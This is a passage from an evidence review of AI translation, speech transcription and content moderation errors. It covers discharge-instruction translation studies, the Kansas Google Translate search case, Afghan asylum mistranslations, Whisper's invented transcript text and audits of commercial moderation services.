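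Only one translation received a 3, a score the researchers considered substandard. One reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". On review, the team accepted it as one of several Spanish terms, along with *concusión*, and attributed the objection to regional vocabulary. They suggest that future prompts could include the patient's nationality or dialect, situational context that the discharge note may not contain.

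These are excellent results, especially because typed notes, with their misspellings and shorthand, are harder to translate than standard text. But finding no unacceptable translations in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study also covers only one hospital and one language, and it had no professional translations for comparison.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reported weaker results for the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, which averaged 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 on a 5-point scale across Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. It used only four texts of 65 to 109 words, and one translator per language rated the translations.

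The paper reports that Copilot and Google Translate "produced a total of five potentially harmful translation errors", which could mean five each or five together. In the breakdown by language, each tool had two Albanian texts and one Portuguese text with potential for harm, and no Vietnamese ones. If each of those six translations had at least one harmful error, the two tools can't have made only five together. Five each is possible if some translations had more than one. The safest figure is three potentially harmful translations out of 12 for each tool.

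The translators identified no dangerous errors in ChatGPT-4's translations, but their comments show that some of the translations were inaccurate. ChatGPT-4 mistranslated the diagnosis in the Albanian text about chest pain and left out "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in the one about vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. The translator evidently didn't consider these errors dangerous, but another translator might have.

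Some of the comments describe contextual errors. In the pregnancy text, Google Translate translated "dates" into Albanian as "appointments", although the word probably refers to how far along the pregnancy is. In the chest pain text, both the Albanian and the Portuguese translator wanted all three tools to leave the medicine's name in English because the patient has to recognise it at an American pharmacy, where even a correct translation may not help.

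### Differences by language

Studies without a human comparison can't show whether a professional would have done better. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional and machine translations of 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators and Azure AI Translator, a Microsoft system built only for translation, each translated the sections into four languages. Other professional translators then graded both sets without knowing which was which.

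The table shows how often the reviewers found a clinically impactful error, meaning one they expected to delay care, impair it or harm the patient. In one such error, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". In another, an instruction for the family to check the position of a nasogastric (feeding) tube became an instruction to check a test tube.

| Language | Sections with an error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with an error: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
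|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Families receive whole instructions, so the last two columns are closer to what they would experience. In Spanish, 8 of the 34 machine translations and 4 of the professional ones had such an error, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. In the other three languages, machine translation was clearly worse.

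The error rates for professional translations are surprisingly high, with graders finding an error that could affect care in 59% of the Chinese ones. The graders probably set a low bar, since the category includes errors that would only delay care. Different people graded each language, so comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between machine and professional translations within a language.

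Results for Vietnamese differ between studies. Martos and colleagues found impactful errors in 82% of machine-translated instructions, while the translator in the four-text comparison found no potential for harm in any of 12 translations. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026) summarises an earlier test by Rao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese, and did poorly in Russian. The studies used different systems and texts. The Seattle instructions had a median length of 243 words, and hospital staff had written them for families rather than for a study. A hospital that wants to know how well a tool works in Vietnamese should probably test it on its own instructions.

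Reviews of the field also find that translation quality varies by language. Karakus, Strechen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging language gaps in healthcare*, screened 2,867 studies and found only ten that met their criteria, four of them on discharge materials. Accuracy was lower in languages with little training text, and they concluded that the tools were not ready for widespread clinical use. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, describes two studies from 2025. In one, by Ray and colleagues, GPT-4o's Spanish translations of children's care instructions were comparable to professional ones. In the other, by Brewster and colleagues, quality varied a good deal across Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish.

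The evidence for Spanish is fairly consistent across systems, hospitals and types of reviewer. Little of the evidence for Somali or Armenian concerns recent language models. Martos and colleagues had tried a language model but chose the older kind of system, partly because the hospital's informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent content. Language models may now translate these languages better than the study's results suggest, but that is no reason to assume that they translate them well.

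Adding local training material doesn't always help either. The Seattle team trained the Microsoft system on between 216 and 1,917 of the hospital's own translated documents per language. When bilingual staff compared the results on two instructions per language, only the Vietnamese version had improved. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali, where it was most needed.

### Type of text and direction

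The kind of document affects which errors are likely. Radiology reports are full of abbreviations and anatomical terms, and discharge instructions use ordinary words in special senses. *Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese*, a 2015 study of health promotion documents, found that wrong word senses were Google Translate's most common type of error, at 40% of the total. That system is long obsolete, but translating "dates" as appointments is the same kind of error.

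In the Seattle sample, 27 of the 34 instructions consisted entirely of standard text. A hospital can pay a professional to translate standard text once and then use it for years, so the case for machine translation is strongest for text that a clinician writes for one patient. Such text made up only a fifth of the sample, so the results mostly describe the translation of standard text, which is easier.

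The direction of translation also seems to matter. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) cites a 2024 systematic review by Genovese and colleagues as finding that tools translate reasonably well from English but substantially worse into it, particularly from non-European languages. This is surprising at first, because translation systems have usually been trained on more English than any other language.

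A likely explanation is that the two directions involve different material. Text translated out of English is often a hospital's own standard wording, while text translated into English may be a patient's speech or message, with idioms and dialect. Lopez Vera gives a hypothetical case in which a patient uses an idiom for tightness in the chest, the system writes "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the clinician delays further tests. The Heidelberg reports were also translated into English, but they were formal texts in a major European language, and two thirds of the ratings were good or excellent. Researchers would have to translate comparable texts both ways to isolate the effect of direction.

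A hospital can simplify its own English before translating it, but it cannot control how patients write. If a patient's translated message seems odd, the clinician can at least ask the patient what it means.

Questions in a translated patient questionnaire should also measure the same thing as the originals. In *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google Translate on questions for patients who had undergone breast or facial surgery. They compared the output with official human translations in six languages using METEOR, an automatic score of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.91 in Dutch and 0.31 in Arabic, where none of the three tools reached 0.5.

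That gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. By default, the scoring software looks up word stems and synonyms only for English. Arabic words take many prefixes and endings, so harmless variations can lower the score a lot. The questions also differed between languages, except within the pairs and groups that shared a questionnaire.

Lu and colleagues also had the three tools translate every version back into English and compared the results with the original questions. GPT-4's translations scored 0.81 on average and the human ones 0.76. The higher score doesn't show that GPT-4 translated better, because a word-for-word translation tends to come back close to the original even if no native speaker would put the question that way. A translator who adapts a question for local patients will lose points. The researchers recommend using machine translation to support human translators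 and advise against replacing them with it.

### When the alternative is no translation

Patients at a hospital that rejects machine translation may not get professional translations instead, because most go home before these are ready. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional translation usually takes several days, or 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances.

Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, checked the records of 100 inpatients at a New England hospital who preferred a language other than English. Only 8% had received written instructions in that language. The discharges dated from 2017 to 2022. The researchers sampled 20 records from each of five language groups:

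| Preferred language | Instructions in that language |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 of 20 |
| Haitian Creole | 2 of 20 |
| Cape Verdean Creole | 1 of 20 |
| Vietnamese | 1 of 20 |
| All others | 0 of 20 |

The 8% figure gives every group equal weight, so it is not the hospital's overall rate. If Spanish speakers outnumbered the others, the overall rate would have been higher. Practice also varies between settings. In *Unveiling the gaps*, a 2025 study of emergency department discharges, 55% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in that language, compared with 99% of English speakers.

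Some patients who receive no official translation still get a machine translation. Carreras Tartak and colleagues say that clinicians who attempt a translation often use tools such as Google Translate, without the hospital's approval and without a record that anyone could check later. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, clinicians and families had misgivings about AI but liked the idea of instant translations of discharge papers. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, argue that translation assisted by language models could close the gap in official translation if hospitals knew how to introduce it.

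Giving Spanish speakers English instructions is hard to defend when a tested translation system is available. In Seattle, the machine made errors about as often as a professional translator, and reviewers found almost nothing to object to in the Boston sample that Carreras Tartak and colleagues used. The choice is much harder for Somali speakers. Nearly every machine-translated Somali instruction had an error that graders thought could affect care, but a family given English instructions it cannot read also misses the warning signs and doses.

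A bad translation can be worse than none if it keeps people from asking for help. Someone who can't understand a page of English knows it, but someone with a readable translation may not realise that its instructions are wrong. Readers of the Somali translations had at least some warning, since graders rated the fluency at only 2.08 out of 5. Readers will lose that warning if language models become fluent in these languages before they become accurate.

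Machines tend to make the most errors in the languages in which patients most often go without a translation. If hospitals adopt the tools only where they work well, Spanish speakers will benefit first, although they were already the best served of the five groups in New England.

Translation also can't supply information that is missing from the English document. In *Unveiling the gaps*, 61% of patients who preferred another language received written advice on when to return to hospital, compared with 91% of English speakers. Austad and colleagues found a smaller difference in the quality of this advice. They also found that instructions for both groups required the reading skills of a 13- to 15-year-old, so even an accurate translation could be too difficult for many recipients.

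### What the patient did next

The harm ratings in these studies are experts' predictions. The patient has only the translated document, but may have spoken to a nurse through an interpreter, know the drug from earlier treatment, or ask a relative who reads English. An error that experts consider dangerous may therefore cause no harm. A sentence that experts accept can also confuse a patient who has never heard the medical term it uses.

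Briva-Iglesias similarly argues that research on written medical translation tends to judge the quality of the text and neglect whether patients understand it and act correctly. The Heidelberg study has the same limit, because no one checked whether a doctor at a second hospital made a different decision after reading the translated reports.

Researchers could measure the effect on readers more directly by testing whether people can get the right facts from a translation, without asking anyone to rate it. Balk, Chung and colleagues (2013) did this in *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports*. They used Google Translate on 50 medical papers, ten in each of five languages. Researchers who could not read those languages extracted data from the translations, and the team checked their answers against those of fluent readers of the originals.

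A hospital could do the same with discharge instructions. It could ask patients or parents, in their own language, which medicines to take, which to stop and when to come back, then compare the answers of those given a machine translation with the answers of those given a professional translation or only the English. It could also phone them a few days later to find out what they had actually done.

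## Case reports from courts, asylum offices and translators

A case report traces something that happened to a person back to the wording that led to it. A complete report gives the source text, the output, the person who relied on it and the decision that followed. One such case proves that an error can get past everyone involved and affect a decision, but case reports cannot give an error rate, because nobody counts the translations that caused no trouble and unnoticed errors are never reported. Court records are usually the best source because each side can challenge the other's evidence, but even a court may have to guess what the software produced.

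### A search on a Kansas highway

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration on Interstate 70. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' June 2018 *Memorandum and Order* in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered in Spanish or broken English. Wolting learned from these answers that the driver was going to see an uncle in Kansas City and that the car belonged to his girlfriend.

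Wolting then asked to search the car. He testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. He said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go" and told him not to steal his money, which was $7,700 in cash. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. He had no warrant, so the prosecution needed to show that Cruz-Zamora had agreed to the search.

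Google Translate rendered the question as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which it translated back into English as "Can I find the car". *Buscar* means to look for something, and Spanish has other verbs for going through a car, such as *registrar*. In English, "search the car" and "search for the car" mean different things, so the wording alone was enough to choose the right verb. A translator who knew that a police officer was asking would have had no doubt.

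Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter who reviewed the recording, counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he seemed to be reading out a question about having "a driver for the license". The patrol car's camera recorded his answers, but nobody saved what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. The Spanish question is therefore a reconstruction from Wolting's testimony, and Google may have changed its system between the stop and the test.

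The judge excluded the drugs from evidence. The government had to show that Cruz-Zamora had agreed clearly and freely, so the ruling does not establish that the mistranslation misled him. His remark about the money suggests he knew the trooper would look inside the car, but he testified that he did not realise he had a choice.

The government also argued that Wolting had relied on Google's translation in good faith. A federal court in Texas had accepted this argument in 2017 in *United States v. Salas Antuna*, where the officer had also used "Puedo buscar". The Kansas judge pointed out that the Texas officer had first asked in English, and that Salas Antuna had responded by opening the trunk. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, adds that the officer had already asked him twice about "drogas". The same wrong verb mattered less in Texas because there was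 other evidence that the driver had understood. The Kansas judge accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search.

### A greeting and a bulldozer

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself smiling, with a coffee and a cigarette in his hand, next to a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement where he worked. He captioned it "good morning" in Arabic. According to the Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post.

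*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) cites a police spokeswoman who confirmed the arrest, but the role of the translation is less certain. Police told reporters that they had arrested a man by mistake on suspicion of incitement and then released him, but *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017) reports that they would neither confirm nor deny the details published in Haaretz.

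The cause of the error is also unclear. Madhyamam's *Facebook's automatic translate lands Palestinian man in jail* repeats the Times of Israel's explanation that a single letter separates the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" from "hurt them". Language Log, a blog by linguists, found the explanation in Haaretz puzzling. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* notes that Facebook had announced a move to neural translation that August, so old technology may not be to blame.

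The context the police had made the mistranslation more believable. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photo seemed to support the translation, although the coffee fitted a morning greeting at least as well. Comparing Facebook's Hebrew version with its English one would not have exposed the error either, because the two roughly agreed. Someone who could read Arabic would probably have cleared up the mistake in seconds.

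### "I" and "we" in an asylum claim

The best-known asylum case comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). A woman who had fled Afghanistan said in her first interviews that she had experienced a particular event alone. Her written statement seemed to say that others were with her, and a US judge rejected her claim because the two accounts did not match. Uma Mirkhail, who works with Respond Crisis Translation, a coalition of more than 2,500 translators, reviewed the papers and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

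If this is right, the translation created a contradiction, which the judge then treated as a reason to doubt the woman. A judge who reads only the English statement cannot tell whether such a contradiction comes from the translation or from a false story. Checking the disputed sentence against the Pashto would have shown which it was, but someone has to suspect the translation before making that check.

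This case is much less well documented than the Kansas case. The court papers are not public, and Rest of World does not name the tool, quote the Pashto sentence or say who ran the translation. The last point matters for deciding who was at fault. Asylum seekers often have to translate their own documents and use free tools because they cannot pay for help, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*. But a lawyer, a volunteer or a contractor could also have used the tool.

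The reports differ even on basic facts. Rest of World describes a Pashto speaker and dates the episode to 2020. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an unnamed translator gives a "recent example" with the same error and result, but in Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions at least one rejected claim "in the past year". These may be two cases, or one case with some details wrong, so the reports can't be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

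Later accounts of the case left out the uncertainty. The legal news site Above the Law used it as an example of what happens when the US government translates asylum requests with AI. It also wrote that immigration officials use Google Translate in reviewing asylum applications. Rest of World had reported, more narrowly, that officials had instructions in 2019 to use it to check applicants' social media accounts. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats the Afghan case and adds that some people have gone through court hearings with only machine translation, but names none of those cases.

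### The 40% estimate

The 40% figure that TRT World reported seems to have changed in a similar way. In the Rest of World article, Muhammed Yaseen of Respond Crisis Translation's Afghan team predicted that at least 40% of decisions on refugees' applications would be incorrect if organisations relied on machines. A few months later the group's founder, Ariel Koren, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that one of the group's translators had estimated that 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on had already run into problems.

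The matching numbers probably come from a forecast that someone later repeated as a count, though two translators might have arrived at the same number separately. Either way, the estimate came with no list of cases and no definition of a problem. People also tend to bring their papers to such a group after something has gone wrong, so even a careful count of its files would overstate how common problems are among all applicants.

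Respond Crisis Translation provides human translation and says it does not use machine translation, so it has a stake in the debate. Its claims should be checked against documents but not dismissed, since few others see both the original statements and the refusals. In a survey described by the University of Edinburgh, only about 2% of respondents' machine translations involved higher-stakes settings such as dealing with police or healthcare workers. That figure is also a poor guide to asylum cases, because people in immigration detention are unlikely to be well represented in such a survey and may have no way to communicate except machine translation.

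### Several errors in one application

A Brazilian man whom reporters call Carlos had no alternative to machine translation. He spoke Portuguese, could not read or write, and spent six months in immigration detention in California before his release in May 2020. According to Context, he filled in his asylum papers using a tablet that recorded his voice and an app that translated what he said. Browning (2025), in *The Automation of Deportation*, a law review article that draws on Guardian reporting, adds that staff who spoke only English and Spanish tried to help him, and that the tool could not process his regional dialect.

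The application turned Carlos's home city, Belo Horizonte, into "beautiful horizon". The part about what he had suffered read "THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON". *Gangue* is Portuguese for "gang". Some of these errors may have come from speech recognition rather than translation, since an app that misrecognizes a word will translate the wrong word. Carlos could not check either step, because he could not read the app's text in any language.

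Samara Zuza, the translator who later worked with him, thinks the errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. She may be right, but he also got a human translator's help before his release, and a better-presented case could have succeeded for several reasons. Browning's article also describes a woman fleeing domestic violence who called her father *mi jefe*, a colloquial use of the Spanish for "my boss". The tool translated it literally and her application failed, but the article does not give the reasons for the refusal, so the mistranslation may not have caused it.

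A translation tool can count against applicants even when its output is accurate. Browning describes two Canadian immigration cases, from 2017 and 2018, in which couples had used translation apps to talk to each other. In one, the decision-makers took the app as a sign that the language barrier was too great for a real marriage. In the other, they saw it as a lack of effort to learn English, which made them doubt the relationship.

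### What specialist translators find

Translators who check AI output for a living can often catch errors before anyone relies on them. Realtid, citing the BBC's 2026 reporting, describes how Ariella Baltié, the legal translator who found *le demandeur* mistranslated, found another serious error near the start of the same text. *Madame X, épouse Y* is a standard French formula for a woman's name and her husband's, but the AI translated it as X marrying Y. Baltié's client had translated the documents with AI and then asked her to check them, according to Таралеж's *Ерата на AI*, a Bulgarian article on the same reporting.

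Carol Bereuter, the medical translator, had seen an AI translation that changed μ, the symbol for "micro", to "milli". A patient given 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 50 micrograms would get a thousand times the intended dose. Neither example includes the system's name or version, so nobody can retest the system to see whether it still makes the error.

*Épouse* can be a noun meaning "wife" or a verb meaning "marries", so the AI chose a possible reading that was wrong for a legal document. The other error is of a different kind, because μ in a unit of measurement never means "milli". The table classifies the errors from this section in the same way.

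| Source | Output | What settles the meaning | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Search the car" | *Buscar el auto*, "look for the car" | No "for" after "search"; a police officer is asking | Contextual |
| *Madame X, épouse Y* | X marries Y | The comma; the conventions of legal documents | Contextual |
| *Mi jefe* | "My boss" | She is talking about her father; colloquial usage | Contextual |
| *Belo Horizonte* | "Beautiful horizon" | He is naming his home city | Contextual |
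| μ in a dose | "Milli" | The symbol itself | Plain slip |
| *Gangue* | "Gangue" | The word itself | Missing vocabulary, or a speech recognition error |
| "Good morning" in Arabic | "Attack them" | Possibly a single letter | Probably a misread word |
| "I" in Pashto or Dari | "We" | Unknown without the original sentence | Unclear |

A pharmacist might catch the dose because it is far outside the normal range, and a program could check that numbers and units match the source. Neither check would catch the *épouse* error, because the English sentence is plausible.

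Translators tend to recall memorable errors, but some organisations log every correction. John Zimmerman's Open Knowledge Association, which has used AI to help translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles, studied 119 of them in ten language pairs. Realtid reports that the association's translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. Three quarters of the corrections dealt with errors the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. The association depends on AI translation, so its interests are opposed to those of Respond Crisis Translation, yet Zimmerman also concludes that the texts cannot be published unchecked. These percentages should not be applied to asylum statements or court papers, which are very different from encyclopedia articles.

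### A test of answers to refugees' questions

In 2025 Respond Crisis Translation tested language models with Taraaz, a non-profit that studies AI and human rights. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small the kinds of questions that refugees ask about healthcare, asylum and other legal processes, school enrolment and digital surveillance. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations, comparing the answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish with those in English. They judged accuracy, fairness, tone and empathy, and whether a person could act on the advice.

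*Lost in AI mistranslation* tested how well models answered questions, not how well they translated. A bad answer could come from poor Pashto, poor knowledge of asylum law or a failure to consider the person's position, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same models would translate a written statement.

Respond Crisis Translation reports that all three models did worse in the other languages than in English. The gaps in accuracy, tone and empathy were largest for Kurdish and Pashto, and one linguist described some of the Kurdish output as complete nonsense. The published summary does not include the size of the gaps or how often the linguists agreed with one another.

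Some of the failures were strictly contextual errors. A Farsi answer about a political refugee suggested contacting the Iranian embassy. Many Iranians abroad could safely follow that advice, but this person had fled the government that runs the embassy. The question included that fact, but the model did not use it.

In another scenario, someone with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss said they could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. Every answer in Pashto, Arabic and Kurdish listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list them and advised professional care instead. The model could evidently recognise the danger at least sometimes, so missing medical knowledge alone cannot explain the difference.

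The researchers also used a Gemini model to evaluate the same answers. The linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy 241 times and the model 159 times. The linguists often chose "unsure" when asked about fairness, while the model never did. In several cases, the model's evaluation cited a safety warning that the answer did not contain. This is more serious than a difference of opinion because anyone can check it against the text. The linguists work with refugees and knew the purpose of the study, so some of the other differences may reflect their stricter standards. All three models have since been replaced by newer ones, so repeating the study would be more useful than debating these results further.

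### The companies' replies and human interpreters

When Context asked about asylum cases in 2023, a Google spokesperson said that the company rigorously tested Google Translate in each of its 133 languages and that the service was free. OpenAI declined to comment but referred to its policies, which barred using its models for high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum. The Big Word, a British company that had offered a refugee organisation a product using machine translation, did not respond to Rest of World.

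Google's answer concerns the general quality of translation in each language, so any particular statement could still contain a serious error. OpenAI's rule applies to governments that make decisions, and does not clearly cover an asylum seeker who uses a chatbot to fill in a form. Isaac Caswell, an engineer at Google Translate, says more directly in BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings* that people should not use AI translation unchecked in professional, high-stakes situations.

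Human translations also contain errors, as the professional translations of discharge instructions in Seattle showed. In the Kansas case, the government argued that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a live interpreter any more than he can check Google Translate. That is true at the roadside, but an interpreter can notice when someone looks puzzled, ask what the officer means and rephrase the question.

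The Kansas hearing also included a disputed human translation. Just before Cruz-Zamora said "yeah, go", he said *cómo*, which the interpreter Johana Garcia translated in the transcript as "how". Gardner testified that it could also mean "what?" or "what do you mean?", which makes much more sense as a response to a confusing question. Garcia had made the kind of literal choice that both interpreters criticised in Google Translate. The court had the recording, so a second interpreter could listen to it and correct her, but nobody could check the question on the laptop screen in the same way.

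## Audits of transcription, content moderation and news summaries

Prisons, clinics and employers now use software to transcribe recordings like the one in the Kansas case, and many people who read a transcript never listen to the audio.

Speech recognition works much like translation, with a recording in place of the source text. Clear speech mostly determines the next word, but a pause or a mumble gives little evidence, so the model relies on what usually follows the words so far.

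A transcription model that writes "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins" has made a contextual error. The two phrases sound alike, but the model should have used the word "orchestra" to choose between them. The best-known audits of transcription measure fabrications, such as a sentence transcribed where the recording is silent.

### Sentences nobody said

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, in April and May 2023. They used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran every segment through Whisper twice. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more than the person had said, then checked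 these by hand. The method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript continued with a mixing bowl and softened butter, and the second with instructions to dip sticks in egg wash. Both are likely ways for a recipe to continue.

Whisper invented text in 1.4% of segments. Koenecke and colleagues judged the content harmful in 38% of the transcripts with inventions, because it described violence, made up people or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster or an official website. Ten minutes of speech cut up in the same way would make about 60 segments, and if inventions occur independently, the chance of at least one would be slightly better than even.

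The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses explain the difference, since 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others. Pauses seem to explain only part of it, though. In their statistical model, going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, other things being equal.

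These rates are out of date. When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023 on the 187 segments that had produced inventions, only 12 still did. They also ran those segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked the segments because Whisper failed on them, which favoured its competitors. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other systems (Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR) produced text for 25% to 29% of noise recordings that should have had none. The developers of a competing method chose those recordings, so the figures may make the three systems look worse than they are, but the problem isn't confined to one company.

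The usual accuracy measure for transcripts cannot detect this fault in a recording without speech. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the person said. If nobody spoke, N is zero and the rate is undefined. Researchers instead count how often a system writes anything at all. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, a later version. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same version on their own test recordings. The choice of sounds evidently matters a great deal, and neither figure is a rate for ordinary conversations. The 2025 count also included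 applause markers, which might be a fair description of some recordings.

Aparin and colleagues cut their figure from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, which slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss of accuracy. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) offers a simpler remedy, a list of the phrases Whisper most often invents, which software can find and remove. Such a list would catch "thanks for watching", but probably not an invented relative or illness.

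Fixing Whisper does not automatically fix other products. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other systems, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, and argues that this can spread Whisper's defects. The defects do not necessarily spread in full, since *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper made up less text than the original on long recordings.

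### From transcript to clinical note

Koenecke and colleagues warn that an invented passage in a patient's notes could list drugs that nobody prescribed. Their recordings were research interviews in which people retold fairy tales or described pictures, so the 1.4% is not a rate for medical consultations. The noise tests are even less representative of consultations.

A clinical note-taking tool typically also uses a language model to condense the transcript into a note. This step can introduce contextual errors even if the transcript is perfect. For example, a patient might say that her mother had a stroke at fifty, and the note might wrongly list the stroke in the patient's own history. A search for invented content may not find this error, because the recording does mention a stroke.

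Omissions are harder to notice than inventions. A doctor who reads the note right after the visit may be surprised by a drug she never mentioned, but she has nothing in front of her to remind her that the patient also described chest pain. An audit of these tools therefore needs the recording as well as the note. It should count inventions, omissions and wrong attributions separately, because the transcript can have a low word error rate even when the second step leaves out information or attributes it to the wrong person.

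### How software scores a post

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, hides or leaves up. A typical moderation service scores each post between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm, such as hate or harassment. The platform chooses a threshold and acts on posts that score above it.

The threshold can take account of harm, which a translation system that always picks the likeliest wording does not do. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, a the cost of removing a harmless post and b the cost of leaving a hateful one up. Removal is the better choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, or

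p > a / (a + b).

If leaving a hateful post up is four times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should remove any post with a probability of being hateful above 0.2. This works only if the software's score is a good estimate of that probability. No threshold can separate two posts that the software cannot distinguish.

Image moderation has the same problem. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google's software had flagged a father's photographs of his child as abuse, although he had taken them for a doctor. Such software matches features of the picture, which are the same whether a parent sends it to a clinic or an abuser shares it. The sender's purpose is situational context, which the picture may not show.

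In other cases the post itself makes its purpose clear. In 2020 Instagram removed a post that used photographs of breasts to raise awareness of cancer symptoms. The Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA* found that the company's rules expressly allowed such images. The Board is an outside body that reviews individual decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Meta must carry out its rulings. Meta later improved its software for recognising health content and text laid over images. According to the Board's *Educational Posts About Ovulation* (2024), these changes sent 3,500 more posts to human reviewers over 30 days in 2023. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers kept up. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* records that in 2026 Meta removed an educational Instagram video about the anatomy of the vulva, then restored it behind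 a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

### Words that stand in for hate

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services: one each from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They could not see the systems' internal workings, so they changed the input and observed how the score changed.

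In one experiment, researchers replaced a word for a majority group with a word for a minority group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The meaning stayed neutral, so the score should not have changed, but it rose by an average of 0.24 for words such as "gay". In another experiment, they masked words to find which contributed most to a wrong decision. In sentences that services had wrongly flagged, words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were often among the biggest contributors.

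A group's name is a surface cue for hate because hateful posts often mention the group. In one collection of posts used in the audit, people had labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral group name. A program trained on that collection could flag all of those sentences and be right 85% of the time, but it would mislabel every harmless one.

Services that rely on such cues also miss hate that doesn't contain them. In a collection of short, openly hostile posts, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless sentences and missed 20% of the hateful ones. In a collection where the hate was mostly implied, it wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 52%. Google's service marked 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic when only 200 were, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

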